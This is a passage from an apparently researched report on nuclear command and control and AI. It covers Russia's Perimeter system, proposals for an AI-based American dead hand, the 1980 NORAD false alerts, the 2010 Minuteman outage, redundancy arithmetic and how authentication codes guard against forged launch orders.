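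According to Podvig, the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States, which is odd if Perimeter was mainly meant to deter an attacker. In a passage that WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reproduces, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, another of *Wired*'s sources, said the system was there to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who hears that missiles may be on their way and expects to be dead in ten minutes has a strong reason to launch at once. If he trusts that retaliation will follow his death, he can wait to find out whether the warning is real. This purpose fits the rest of the procedure, which let leaders put off the decision until explosions had confirmed the attack. But the restraint depends on leaders trusting, under extreme stress, a system that nobody could fully test.

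### Its present state

Russia probably still has Perimeter in some form. Lowther and McGiffin cite an interview, recent when they wrote, in which Colonel General Viktor Yesin said the system was functioning and had been improved. They describe him as a former commander of Russia's missile forces, but an Interfax report translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* says he led the forces' main staff from 1994 to 1996. Either job would have taught him a good deal about the system at the time, but it is harder to judge what he knows about later upgrades. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that in November 2020 President Vladimir Putin urged officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command systems, however modern they already were. Russia had also opened a new national defence command centre in December 2014, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early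 Warning Systems*. The Nautilus paper warns that technical faults and human mistakes are more dangerous when the Russian and American militaries have no contact.

Russia's published doctrine now allows for an earlier launch. The 2020 version reserved the right to use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles had been launched at Russia or its allies, and a 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects such statements may serve to keep an attacker uncertain. He sees signs that the basic procedure has stayed the same, because the reasons for it have not changed. If he is wrong and Russia would now launch on warning, Perimeter has lost much of its value as a restraint on hasty leaders. There is no public evidence that the upgrades added machine learning to Perimeter.

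### Rockets, aircraft and letters

The United States once had command rockets too. The Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS) carried radio transmitters into space in place of a warhead. The Air Force first put it on small Blue Scout rockets at three sites in Nebraska in 1962, then on Minuteman II missiles at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri from 1967. A command post or missile crew would load a voice recording of up to 90 seconds, and the transmitters would broadcast it for up to half an hour to any bomber or ground station in their line of sight. In a test in October 1974, a station in Hawaii received one message for 22 minutes and another for 14. The Air Force shut the system down in 1991 as satellite links replaced it.

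ERCS transmitted orders but had no part in deciding whether to retaliate. The president or a lawful successor would authorise the order, and the rocket would transmit it if ordinary links had failed. The crews who received it still had to check the codes and launch their own weapons. If an ERCS rocket had been fired by mistake, those crews should not have launched unless its recording held a valid order. The flight itself could have been dangerous, since foreign warning sensors would probably have detected a Minuteman launch but could not have shown that the missile carried only a radio.

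Airborne command posts protect both the equipment for sending orders and a general or admiral who can give them. They could also load a message into an ERCS rocket and launch it remotely. In this system, the equivalent of a false trigger would be an officer wrongly concluding that the national leadership was dead. The officer would presumably have genuine codes, and the missile crews could not detect the mistake. But the officer could call other command posts to ask what had happened, and because the aircraft is hard to destroy, there may be time to wait for an answer.

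In peacetime, the British prime minister writes by hand to the captain of each missile submarine with instructions for what to do if all communication with Britain ends. The captain has to judge whether that has happened. In principle, a letter can order retaliation, forbid it or leave the choice to the captain, and an adversary who doesn't know which can't count on any of them.

A false trigger could occur if a captain mistook a long radio failure for the destruction of the country. If the letter ordered retaliation, the result could be a nuclear attack in peacetime. The captain has much more time than a silo crew, because a hidden submarine does not have to fire before incoming missiles arrive. Its crew can keep listening for a signal before anyone acts on the letter. Perimeter's reserve post, on land and in the middle of an attack, might not have had that long.

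### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Lowther and McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own AI-based automated response system. The article caused a stir, and Field (2019) noted in *Strangelove redux* that the proposed system was eerily similar to the Soviet one.

Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, and ballistic missiles cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Radar may not detect a stealthy cruise missile, and an attacker could use such missiles first, against the command system. If detecting the attack, holding the conference and writing the message take longer than the missile's flight, no order goes out. An adversary who believes this may conclude that a surprise attack would go unpunished, which is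 dangerous even if the adversary is wrong.

Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide beforehand which response fits which kind of attack. Software would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat. They weigh it against three alternatives. The United States could make its forces able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept many deaths and perhaps the loss of its leadership. It could strike first if intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could place its own fast weapons near its adversaries' borders to push them into arms control.

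Deciding in advance has some advantages. A president who chose the responses in peacetime could take weeks over them, consult lawyers and commanders, and change the plan if it looked unwise. In an attack, the same president might have less than six minutes and incomplete information. Retaliation would also no longer depend on one person surviving, which would serve the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

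Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI often fails and that nobody can train a system on repeated nuclear wars the way programmers trained a Go program on repeated games. They think a narrow system that picks among planned options would be easier to build than one that learns. They say they care more about solving the time problem than about this solution.

Perimeter could act only after nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. The American proposal drops both conditions, because a system built to beat a missile that arrives in six minutes can't wait for them. It might therefore launch while the president was alive and trying to find out whether the warning was true. Yarynich's argument for Perimeter, that it lets leaders wait, does not support this proposal.

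In *Whither Skynet?*, a reply published within a month, O'Brien (2019) begins by denying that warning times have shrunk very much. Over a long route, Russia's Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle flies more slowly than an ordinary ICBM warhead, so it gives leaders more time, although its target is harder to predict. He also doubts that Russia's nuclear-powered weapons, covered in the section on targeting, would pose much threat to the leadership. Cruise missiles from submarines off the coast could hit Washington with little warning, but he points out that this danger has existed for decades. This argument is weaker, because an old danger can still be serious and a much faster missile would make it worse.

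O'Brien's argument about submarines is stronger. The United States always has ballistic missile submarines at sea, and an attack on Washington would leave them untouched. Their crews can wait longer than six minutes for an order, as long as one eventually comes from someone with the authority to give it. O'Brien therefore favours keeping such a person alive and connected through mobile command posts, redundant equipment and midair refuelling for the next Air Force One. His alternative is letters on the British model. These measures would cover most of the cases that worry Lowther and McGiffin. They might not cover the case in which every lawful successor dies or loses contact, which only the letters would address.

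O'Brien also expects an automated system to receive bad data. Before a war, an adversary has a strong incentive to feed American sensors misleading information. During a war, it would attack satellites and communication links that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. He notes that a program playing Go always has complete information about the board, while a commander in a war may not know whether a radar has gone silent because of a bomb or a broken cable.

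The designers would have to decide how the software should interpret a loss of sensor data. If it treats the loss as a sign of nuclear attack, a conventional strike on a few satellites could start a nuclear war. If it ignores the loss, an attacker who disables the sensors first can prevent the retaliation the system was meant to guarantee. A false trigger would also be worse than in any of the American or British arrangements described above, because software would launch the missiles with no crew to question the order, and nobody could recall them.

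Russian or Chinese planners might see an automated system as a sign that the United States could launch with very little warning, and respond by shortening their own procedures. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, warns that fear of falling behind could push nuclear states to adopt AI whose reliability nobody has verified.

Lowther and McGiffin, however, write that after the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. If Perimeter caused that change, an automated threat can make an adversary more careful. But the United States had another reason to spare Soviet leaders, since ending a war would require someone on the Soviet side who could order a ceasefire. The section on experiments describes surveys that tested how people respond to automated launch threats.

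### Russia's need, and what is known of China

ChinaTalk's 2026 discussion *Nukes and AI* argues that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. The speakers are Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the National Security Council staff, and Chris McGuire, formerly the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia. McGuire wants AI in much of the American NC3 system, especially early warning, but insists that the decision to use nuclear weapons stay with the president.

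The history of the Soviet system makes the claim about Russia plausible. The United States had forward-deployed radars and early-warning satellites that gave its leaders at least several minutes to decide. Soviet radars stood on Soviet territory and detected missiles late, and Podvig writes that adding satellites did not give leaders much more time. Burr and Savranskaya report that geography also made it hard for the Soviet Union to base submarines, so it put more of its weapons on land. A country in that position is more exposed to decapitation than one with many submarines at sea and several airborne command posts.

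One Soviet document that Podvig cites estimated that roughly 15 percent of mobile launchers would probably survive a first strike, enough to destroy 80 American targets. The Soviet Union could therefore still retaliate if an order reached the surviving launchers. This supports having a robust way to send the order more clearly than it supports letting software give it. Command rockets with a crew at the reserve post meet that need. Removing the crew would help only if the reserve post might be destroyed too, and it would expose other countries, especially the United States, to the consequences of a sensor error.

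Far less is known about China. Saltini found much writing on AI and American nuclear command but little public information on the other four nuclear powers she studied, and official sources give few details. Chinese military thinkers discuss "intelligentised" warfare, which would use AI at every level, but this general ambition is not evidence of automation in the order path. No good public source establishes whether China has anything like Perimeter, or how far it relies on computers to send and check launch orders. In 2024 Xi Jinping joined President Biden in a statement on human control of nuclear weapons use, discussed in the section on pledges.

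## Failed circuits: the NORAD false alerts of 1980 and the Wyoming missile outage of 2010

No public record describes a failure of Perimeter's sensors or links, so outsiders have to judge its risks from its design. The United States has published much more about its own failures. In June 1980 a faulty chip put false missile counts on screens at American command posts, and in October 2010 an equipment fault cut 50 nuclear missiles off from their launch crews. Neither case involved AI, an enemy or a launch order. The 1980 fault was in the warning system, before the order path begins, but the part that failed put information into messages and sent them to distant command posts, which the order path also has to do.

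### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collects data from missile-warning satellites and radars. In 1980 it analysed the data inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and sent the results to three other command posts: SAC headquarters in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. Senators Hart and Goldwater explain in *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that NORAD checked that these lines were open by continuously sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles.

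The fault was in a communications multiplexer, a small computer that formed these messages after the main computers finished their analysis. One of its integrated circuits began replacing zeros with twos at random, so different command posts received different false numbers.

The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported to President Jimmy Carter in the US Department of Defense memorandum *False Missile Alert* (1980). At nearly the same time, the screen at the alternate centre showed 9,000. The numbers vanished before anyone took alert measures, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

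At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Washington time, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later many more (200, according to Brown). SAC called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. Within two minutes, SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the alert crews to their bombers and tankers and had them start the engines. Brown explained that SAC took these steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because aircraft on the ground had only minutes to escape. The screen then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed aboard.

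Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 ICBMs. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and the duty officer there called a missile display conference, the lowest of the three conference levels. Such calls were routine. Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 of them from January 1979 through June 1980 for events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and another 147 for possible threats to North America. Soon the Pentagon's screen showed 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

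The duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, the second level, which brings in more senior people. According to Hart and Goldwater, he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. NORAD had already assessed the data as false, according to its chronology in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*. But a conference at this level triggered its own procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed in the air for several hours, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts. The aircraft from which the president would command in a nuclear war taxied into position near Washington but did not take off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

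The New York Times reported that missile crews also went on higher alert and that submarine crews received word of the incident. The Pentagon's fact sheet mentions neither. If the newspaper was right, the false count affected the people who would carry out a launch order, although no one sent them one.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and succeeded on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. After the first alert, programmers had installed a "software trap" to catch a repeat, but it did not identify the error at once, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time the duty officer called only the lowest level of conference, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

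### How officers recognised the error

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons: no satellite or radar had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different data.

The first reason mattered most, and it depended on the wiring. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts, so officers could compare the raw detections with NORAD's summary. NORAD's own screens received their information by a different route from the outgoing messages and never showed a false missile. But this also meant that NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else. Its staff could report that they had detected nothing, but they could not explain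 the numbers on SAC's screen.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and taken only reversible steps. The third level of conference, which brings in the president, had never met. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. He argued, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that officials might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time or if relations had been worse.

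A real launch could have coincided with the false alert in June. On 15 March 1980, less than three months earlier, the Soviet Union had launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the apparent path of one led to a threat assessment conference. A real launch during the June alert would have removed the strongest reason to doubt the warning. The other two reasons would have remained, and four missiles would not have matched the 2,020 on the screen, but officers would have had less time and more reason to believe the warning.

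A false alert can also weaken the response to a real attack, so the faulty chip threatened both halves of the always/never requirement. Hart and Goldwater found "an air of confusion" after the officers had rejected the data, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that followed false data. Brown told Carter he wanted to make sure repeated false alarms did not lead people to ignore a real one.

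### Cheap repairs and what AI could have added

NORAD stopped testing its lines with a blank attack warning and used a standard communications test message instead, so a fault in the test message could no longer look like an attack. This was the simplest repair and probably the most useful. NORAD also added a display of everything it sent to the other posts and an alarm that sounded whenever it sent a real warning message. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that the NORAD commander now had to release every outgoing warning.

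SAC also changed its procedure to require its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. The command posts kept voice lines open to one another so that officers could identify a false display quickly. *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a US Department of Defense memorandum dated 14 June, describes a conference call to make sure that every command understood the new procedures. It was released in January 2025 with parts still blacked out.

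NORAD added two kinds of error check to the messages themselves. A parity check attaches one extra bit to a group of bits so that the number of ones is always even, or always odd. If a fault changes one bit, the count no longer follows that rule. A cyclic redundancy check is stronger. The sender treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carrying, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainder differs. A well-designed 16-bit check catches every error confined to a run of 16 bits and misses about one in 65,000 longer random errors.

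A parity check alone might not have caught all the false numbers. In the usual binary codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ by one bit, so a parity bit on each digit would expose the change. But 0 differs from both 6 and 9 by two bits, and two changes cancel out in a parity check. If the multiplexer used such a code, parity alone would have passed the 6 missiles shown at the Pentagon and the 9,000 at the alternate centre. A cyclic check would have caught both. Those two numbers also fit poorly with the official explanation that the chip inserted only twos.

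Where the check is calculated matters as much as its strength. If the multiplexer had calculated the remainder after its chip changed the digits, the false message would have carried a valid check. NORAD therefore also added programs that tracked each message through the whole process and compared what came out with what went in. These measures would not stop a forger, who can calculate the correct remainder for a false message. The next section describes codes designed to prevent forgery.

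GAO blamed the June alerts on "insufficient software checks" of outgoing messages and judged that NORAD could have prevented them. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, notes that NORAD had added redundant systems but false events had continued.

Machine learning would have added little to these repairs. It could have flagged a count of 2,020 missiles at one command post and none at another as abnormal, but a fixed rule comparing the two could have done the same, and the officers did so by telephone. There was also almost no data to train on. NORAD estimated that faulty equipment produced false data two or three times a year, and it had kept no records of those events before June 1980. Its thousands of routine conferences mostly concerned real sensor detections, not equipment faults. Programmers had designed the software trap that failed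 on 6 June around one example of the fault, and a model trained on so few examples could fail in the same way.

AI might have helped more with finding the bad chip. The fault was hard to trace because it came and went. Several laboratories examined tarnish on the chip's pins and ruled it out as the cause, and in July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again. A program that compared brief errors, such as the six-second one on 28 May, with equipment logs might have led engineers to the multiplexer sooner. It could work from copies of the logs, without being able to alter or block a message.

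Letting a machine-learning program hide warnings it classified as implausible would be much more dangerous, because a real surprise attack would also look unlike anything in its training data.

### October 2010: fifty missiles out of contact

The second failure happened closer to the weapons. Shortly before 2 a.m. on Saturday 23 October 2010, a lieutenant at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming called support staff to report that 50 Minuteman III missiles had lost contact with the launch centre's computers. According to VICE News, he said he had no idea what was happening and then ended the call. The missiles made up one-ninth of the American ICBM force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). Most accounts say the outage lasted about 45 minutes.

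The early explanations differ in emphasis. The Los Angeles Times located the fault in the underground cable system between the launch control centres and the silos. *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010) reported that investigators suspected a faulty circuit board at a control centre. Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, an Air Force spokesman, said that a launch control centre apparently "didn't wait to take its turn" (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*).

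These accounts fit together if the centres share a cable network and take turns querying the missiles. A centre with a bad board might transmit at the wrong moment and drown out the others, so that no crew received a proper reply even though the cables and power supply still worked. This would explain why Thomas denied an outright outage of communications or power. The crews isolated the problem and restored normal operation, and the Air Force kept one centre offline for study.

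The cause was still uncertain several days later. Thomas said the problem could be the part itself, the way technicians had installed it or the way the system had queried it, according to the Taipei Times (2010). The Air Force assigned an Operations Review Board to investigate. The Air Force already knew that the same type of part had failed at two other missile bases, Malmstrom and Minot, in the late 1990s.

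Officials played down the incident. A Pentagon spokesman told the Associated Press (2010) that it was "not a significant disruption", and the Air Force said it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Thomas said several other safety, security and command systems remained available throughout. He also said there was never any danger of an unauthorised launch, and investigators found no sign of tampering.

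The claim about launching probably rests on the airborne launch control system described earlier. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) quotes a report by the journalist Marc Ambinder that the crews in the bunkers could no longer communicate with the missiles, which left an airborne command post to launch them. If so, both sides were partly right, because the United States could still have launched the missiles but the usual crews could not. An aircraft would also have had to be in the right place in time.

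John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, called the outage "a big deal". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said that in 300 24-hour alerts he had seen a single missile lose contact perhaps three or four times. He was troubled that one small circuit board could affect 50 missiles at once.

Bruce Blair, the nuclear command specialist who had written about Perimeter, thought that attention to readiness missed the greater danger of an unauthorised launch. In Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, he argued that the safeguards against one were compromised for 45 minutes. In a 2017 article, reprinted in Asharq Al-Awsat as *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, he wrote that the crews could not have told whether an enemy was trying to launch the missiles.

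Blair was right that the crews lost sight of their missiles, and the fact that the Air Force sent troops to inspect the silos suggests that it did not want to rely on remote monitoring alone. But losing a safeguard does not give an outsider a way to launch. Nothing the Air Force published points to an attempt, and Blair's argument is about what could have happened during the outage. Still, his argument shows why a communications fault can weaken the guarantee that missiles never launch without authorization, as well as the guarantee that they always launch when ordered.

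An independent timer could have limited this fault. Engineers who design shared networks often add one to cut off any transmitter that sends outside its turn. The timer needs no training data and acts in a fraction of a second, but it must have its own circuit because a faulty board may fail to shut itself off.

The case for machine learning is stronger for the 2010 outage than for the 1980 alerts, but still limited. The failures in the 1990s were a warning, and a program that searched maintenance records across all the missile bases might have linked them to small irregularities at F. E. Warren. With only two known cases, however, an engineer's list of parts to inspect might have worked as well. Neither would have replaced the timer, because some boards fail without warning.

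### The arithmetic of backup routes

Noonan's experience shows that the 2010 outage was not ordinary bad luck. Suppose each missile is out of contact 1.3 percent of the time, or four days in 300, which is a generous estimate. If missiles lost contact independently, the probability of all 50 being out of contact at once would have more than 90 zeros after the decimal point. The missiles must therefore have shared something that failed.

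The same reasoning applies to the routes that carry launch orders. If *n* independent routes each fail with probability *q*, the chance that all of them fail is *q*ⁿ. For example, if five such routes each have a 30 percent chance of failing in an attack, the chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. At least one route therefore works 99.76 percent of the time.

Now add a common-cause failure that disables every route and has probability *c*. Either it happens and no message gets through, or it does not happen, with probability 1 − *c*, and the routes fail independently as before. The total chance of failure is:

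*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ

With *c* at 2 percent, this comes to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0024, or about 0.022. The system is now about nine times as likely to fail, and the common cause accounts for almost nine-tenths of the risk. All these numbers are illustrative because the real failure rates are secret and perhaps unknown.

| Illustrative case | *n* | *q* | *c* | Chance that every route fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
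| Five independent routes | 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.0024 |
| The same routes with a common cause | 5 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.0224 |
| Twice as many routes | 10 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.0200 |
| Half the common-cause risk | 5 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.0124 |
| More reliable routes | 5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0203 |
| More reliable routes, with more common-cause risk | 5 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.0303 |

Doubling the number of routes barely helps once a common cause exists, because the total risk of failure can't fall below the common-cause risk, *c*. Halving *c* helps far more. The formula is crude, since a real fault might disable three routes out of five, and an attacker would try to make several fail together. But it shows that *c* matters most, and *c* is also the hardest number to measure. To be 95 percent confident that it is below 2 percent, testers would need about 150 independent trials without a common-cause failure, under conditions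 resembling a nuclear attack.

Carter seems to have had this problem in mind in 1980, when he asked whether the two computer systems were connected. His national security adviser replied in *Missile Warning Incident* (Brzezinski, 1980) that they were, but that the connection had apparently not made them behave the same way.

### What shared software could break

The last two rows of the table describe a choice that could arise with AI. Suppose that learned software cuts each route's chance of failure from 30 to 20 percent by predicting faults and choosing better frequencies. This would be a large improvement for any single route, but with five routes it lowers the total risk only from 0.0224 to 0.0203. If the same software runs on every route and adds more than about 0.2 percentage points of common-cause risk, the whole system becomes less reliable.

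Shared software could add that risk in several ways. A bad update might reach every route on the same day. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake when conditions differed from their training data. Jamming and the effects of nuclear explosions would be such conditions for any model trained in peacetime, and a program that mistook them for equipment faults might shut down links that still worked. An attacker who found one weakness could use it everywhere the software ran.

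The age and disorder of the present network offer some accidental protection against widespread faults. Cortino and Murphy note that specialists often call American NC3 a "patchwork", because the services built it piece by piece over decades. A flaw in SACCS is unlikely to exist in a radio receiver that a different contractor built in a different decade. A patchwork is hard to maintain, and Hays expects digital systems to be faster and more resilient but also to bring new vulnerabilities. If the replacements all run on common software, the network will lose some of the variety that now keeps a flaw in one system from appearing in others.

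As an emergency measure in June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer that, according to the US Department of Defense, had completely different hardware and software from the system that had failed. NORAD's staff lost some of the displays they used for detailed attack assessment, a typical drawback of keeping a backup separate. Designers who use AI in communication links could keep routes similarly separate by running different software on different routes, installing updates on one route at a time, and leaving at least one route with no learned software.

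They would also have to keep the comparison that exposed the false alerts. Officers in 1980 rejected NORAD's numbers because the direct sensor data did not match them. If one machine-learning program had processed both, it might have put the same false missiles on both displays, and the officers would have lost their best reason to doubt the numbers.

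## Forged orders: the naval broadcast weakness and what message codes can guarantee

The error checks that NORAD added after 1980 guard against accidents, not forgery. To prevent forgery, the sender has to attach something to the message that only the holder of a secret could produce. Mathematicians have worked out how much protection such a secret can give, and even a fairly short one gives a great deal. The best-known claim that an outsider might have sent a false launch order to American submarines concerns access to a radio network, not a broken code.

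### The naval broadcast case

The claim comes from Bruce Blair, whose views on Perimeter and the Wyoming outage appear above. In *Hair-Trigger Nukes Risk Catastrophic Terrorism*, Blair (2003) wrote that a Pentagon investigation several years earlier had found that hackers "might be able" to enter the Navy's communications network and transmit a launch order to Trident missile submarines. Submarine crews then received elaborate new instructions for confirming any launch order, and would now reject one that they would previously have carried out at once.

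Blair told the story at least twice more. In *MAD Fiction*, a book review, Blair (2014) placed the investigation in the 1990s and described it as highly classified. He added that Minuteman crews did not get the new procedures because they might not survive a delay during a surprise attack. In his 2017 article, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, he said he had learned of the discovery from interviews with military officials, and he described the new rule as a ban on accepting an unexpected launch order without verifying it through a second source.

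All three accounts come from Blair, and no declassified report or named official appears to have confirmed them. He was well placed to hear of such a finding, because he had been a Minuteman launch-control officer from 1972 to 1974 (Jacobson, *Q&A*, 2018) and had written a report on the command system for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (Los Angeles Times, *Panic at the Pentagon*, 1986). But he also campaigned to take missiles off high alert, and he told the story each time to support that cause.

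Other sources that seem to support Blair concern different things. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2016), Futter repeats an earlier writer's claim that hackers had tried to compromise the extremely low frequency radio that the Navy once used to reach submerged submarines. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, also reported evidence of such attempts. These are accounts of attempted hacking, whereas Blair describes a weakness that investigators found, and he does not mention extremely low frequency radio. The Navy shut those transmitters down in 2004, according to CSIS's *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Yes, Hacking Into Our Nuclear Command and Control Could Actually Happen* reports second-hand that General James Cartwright, a former head of STRATCOM, said American missiles "could be hacked", but this general warning does not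 confirm the naval case.

Blair's account also has a technical gap. A hacker who controlled a transmitter could send a message but would not necessarily have the codes that crews check, so crews should have rejected the order even under the old procedures. Perhaps the investigators thought a hacker could also get valid codes, or perhaps the crews' check was weaker than public descriptions suggest. Blair or the officials he interviewed may also have overstated the danger. It is plausible that investigators found a possible way into the network and that the Navy tightened its procedures in response, but it is much less certain that any crew would have obeyed a false order.

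### How a secret key stops a forger

In the basic scheme, the sender and the receiver share a secret key, a randomly chosen number. The sender puts the message and the key through an agreed calculation and attaches the result, called a tag. The receiver repeats the calculation with their own copy of the key and accepts the message only if the two tags match. *The Complete Weight Enumerator of A Class of Linear Codes* (2015) describes two ways to attack this scheme. In an impersonation attack, the forger sends an invented message and hopes the receiver accepts it. In a substitution attack, the forger intercepts a genuine message and replaces it with another.

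A toy version shows why both are hard. Suppose there are seven possible orders, numbered 0 to 6, and the key is a pair of numbers, *a* and *b*, each from 0 to 6, so there are 49 possible keys. To make the tag, the sender multiplies the order by *a*, adds *b*, divides by 7 and keeps the remainder. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 5, order 3 gives 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, and the tag is 4.

A forger who intercepts order 3 with tag 4 can narrow the 49 possible keys to seven, one for each value of *a*. Those seven keys produce seven different tags for order 5, so any tag the forger chooses has one chance in seven of being right. A forger who has seen nothing has the same chance, because any combination of order and tag fits exactly seven of the 49 keys. More computing power doesn't help in either case, since the intercepted message doesn't reveal which of the seven remaining keys is the real one.

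An authentication tag protects against forged orders only if the sender calculates it from the order itself. If the sender attached the same password to every order, a forger who intercepted one message could copy the password onto a forged order. Public descriptions of the sealed authenticators that American crews use mention matching codes, but not whether the codes change with the content of the order.

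### The limit on any code

Edgar Gilbert, Jessie MacWilliams and Neil Sloane published early results on such codes in 1974, and Gustavus Simmons developed the general theory in the 1980s. Their central result is that for any code with *K* equally likely keys, a forger who can choose between impersonation and substitution can succeed with probability at least 1/√*K*.

The proof is short. Take the message that fits the largest number of keys, and call that number *n*. A forger who sends this message without having seen any other will succeed with probability *n*/*K*. A forger who has intercepted a genuine message knows that the key is one of at most *n*. By picking the likeliest of these and calculating the tag for a different order, the forger succeeds with probability at least 1/*n*. Multiplying the two chances gives:

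(*n*/*K*) × (1/*n*) = 1/*K*

If both chances were below 1/√*K*, their product would be below 1/*K*, so at least one must be 1/√*K* or more. A designer who reduces *n* makes impersonation harder but substitution easier. The best compromise, according to *Authentication over Noisy Channels* (2008), devotes half the key's information to each threat.

With 2⁴⁰ possible keys (about 1.1 trillion), the square root of the number of keys is 2²⁰, so the forger's best chance is at least about one in a million. Doubling the key length to 80 binary digits lowers this minimum to about one in 1.1 trillion.

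The result only sets a limit that no code can beat. A badly designed code with a trillion keys could be far easier to forge, so a guarantee also requires a code that reaches the limit. The toy code does, because √49 is 7. Simmons found another, which *Inner Bound for the Capacity Region of Noisy Channels* (2018) outlines. Simmons's code assigns each key a random subset of the possible messages. About √*K* keys fit any one genuine message, but on average only one of those keys also fits a particular replacement.

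The one-in-a-million figure also depends on how people make and use the keys. If a faulty generator produced only a million of the trillion possible keys, the floor would rise to one in a thousand. The figure applies to each attempt, so a receiver that allowed a thousand guesses without raising an alarm would give a forger roughly one chance in a thousand overall. Reusing a key also raises the floor. When a forger has seen two genuine messages under the same key, the argument above involves three chances instead of two, and the largest must be at least the cube root of 1/*K*. For 2⁴⁰ keys that is about one in 10,000, which is a good reason to replace codes often.

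The calculation also assumes that messages arrive without noise. *Authentication over Noisy Channels* finds that a code designed to exploit noise could cut the forger's chance to 1/*K*. Radio links are noisy, but their designers could not count on a particular level of noise during a nuclear war, so this extra protection would be hard to certify.

The design of the code does not have to be secret. *A class of asymptotically optimal authentication codes with secrecy* (2026) presents a code that both hides and authenticates a message, and assumes, as is usual, that the attacker knows the whole system except the key.

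*On the equivalence of authentication codes and robust (2,2)-threshold schemes* (2019) calls codes of this kind "unconditionally secure", meaning that their protection does not depend on the forger's skill or computing power. An AI model therefore gives a forger no advantage against a sound code with a fresh random key. Many everyday systems use a different kind of code, in which a short key protects many messages because finding it would take an impractical amount of calculation. A mathematical discovery, by a person or an AI model, could in principle weaken such a code. The public record does not establish which kind protects EAMs.

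### Getting around the code

A forger who steals the key succeeds every time, so an attacker has more to gain from targeting the keys, or the software, suppliers, staff and procedures around them, than from attacking the mathematics.

The receiving software must perform the check correctly and display the result accurately. If someone alters it to accept any tag, even a perfect code gives no protection. Weapon software has generally done badly in tests. In 2018 WRAL reported on a GAO review in which testers had taken over operators' terminals. The programmes reviewed included two of the three major classes of nuclear delivery system, but this does not mean that the testers got into either of them.

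An attacker could compromise a system through its suppliers without needing a network connection. Futter warns that someone could insert a fault or hidden program while a component is being made, delivered or maintained. Several experts told him in confidence that some nuclear-armed states rely on foreign hardware and software for their weapons and command systems. The CIA used this route in the 1980s, when it arranged for defective computer chips and altered software to reach Soviet military industry, though historians dispute how much damage they did. Blair complained in 2017 that the United States bought much of its own equipment from commercial sources and lacked adequate control over the supply chain.

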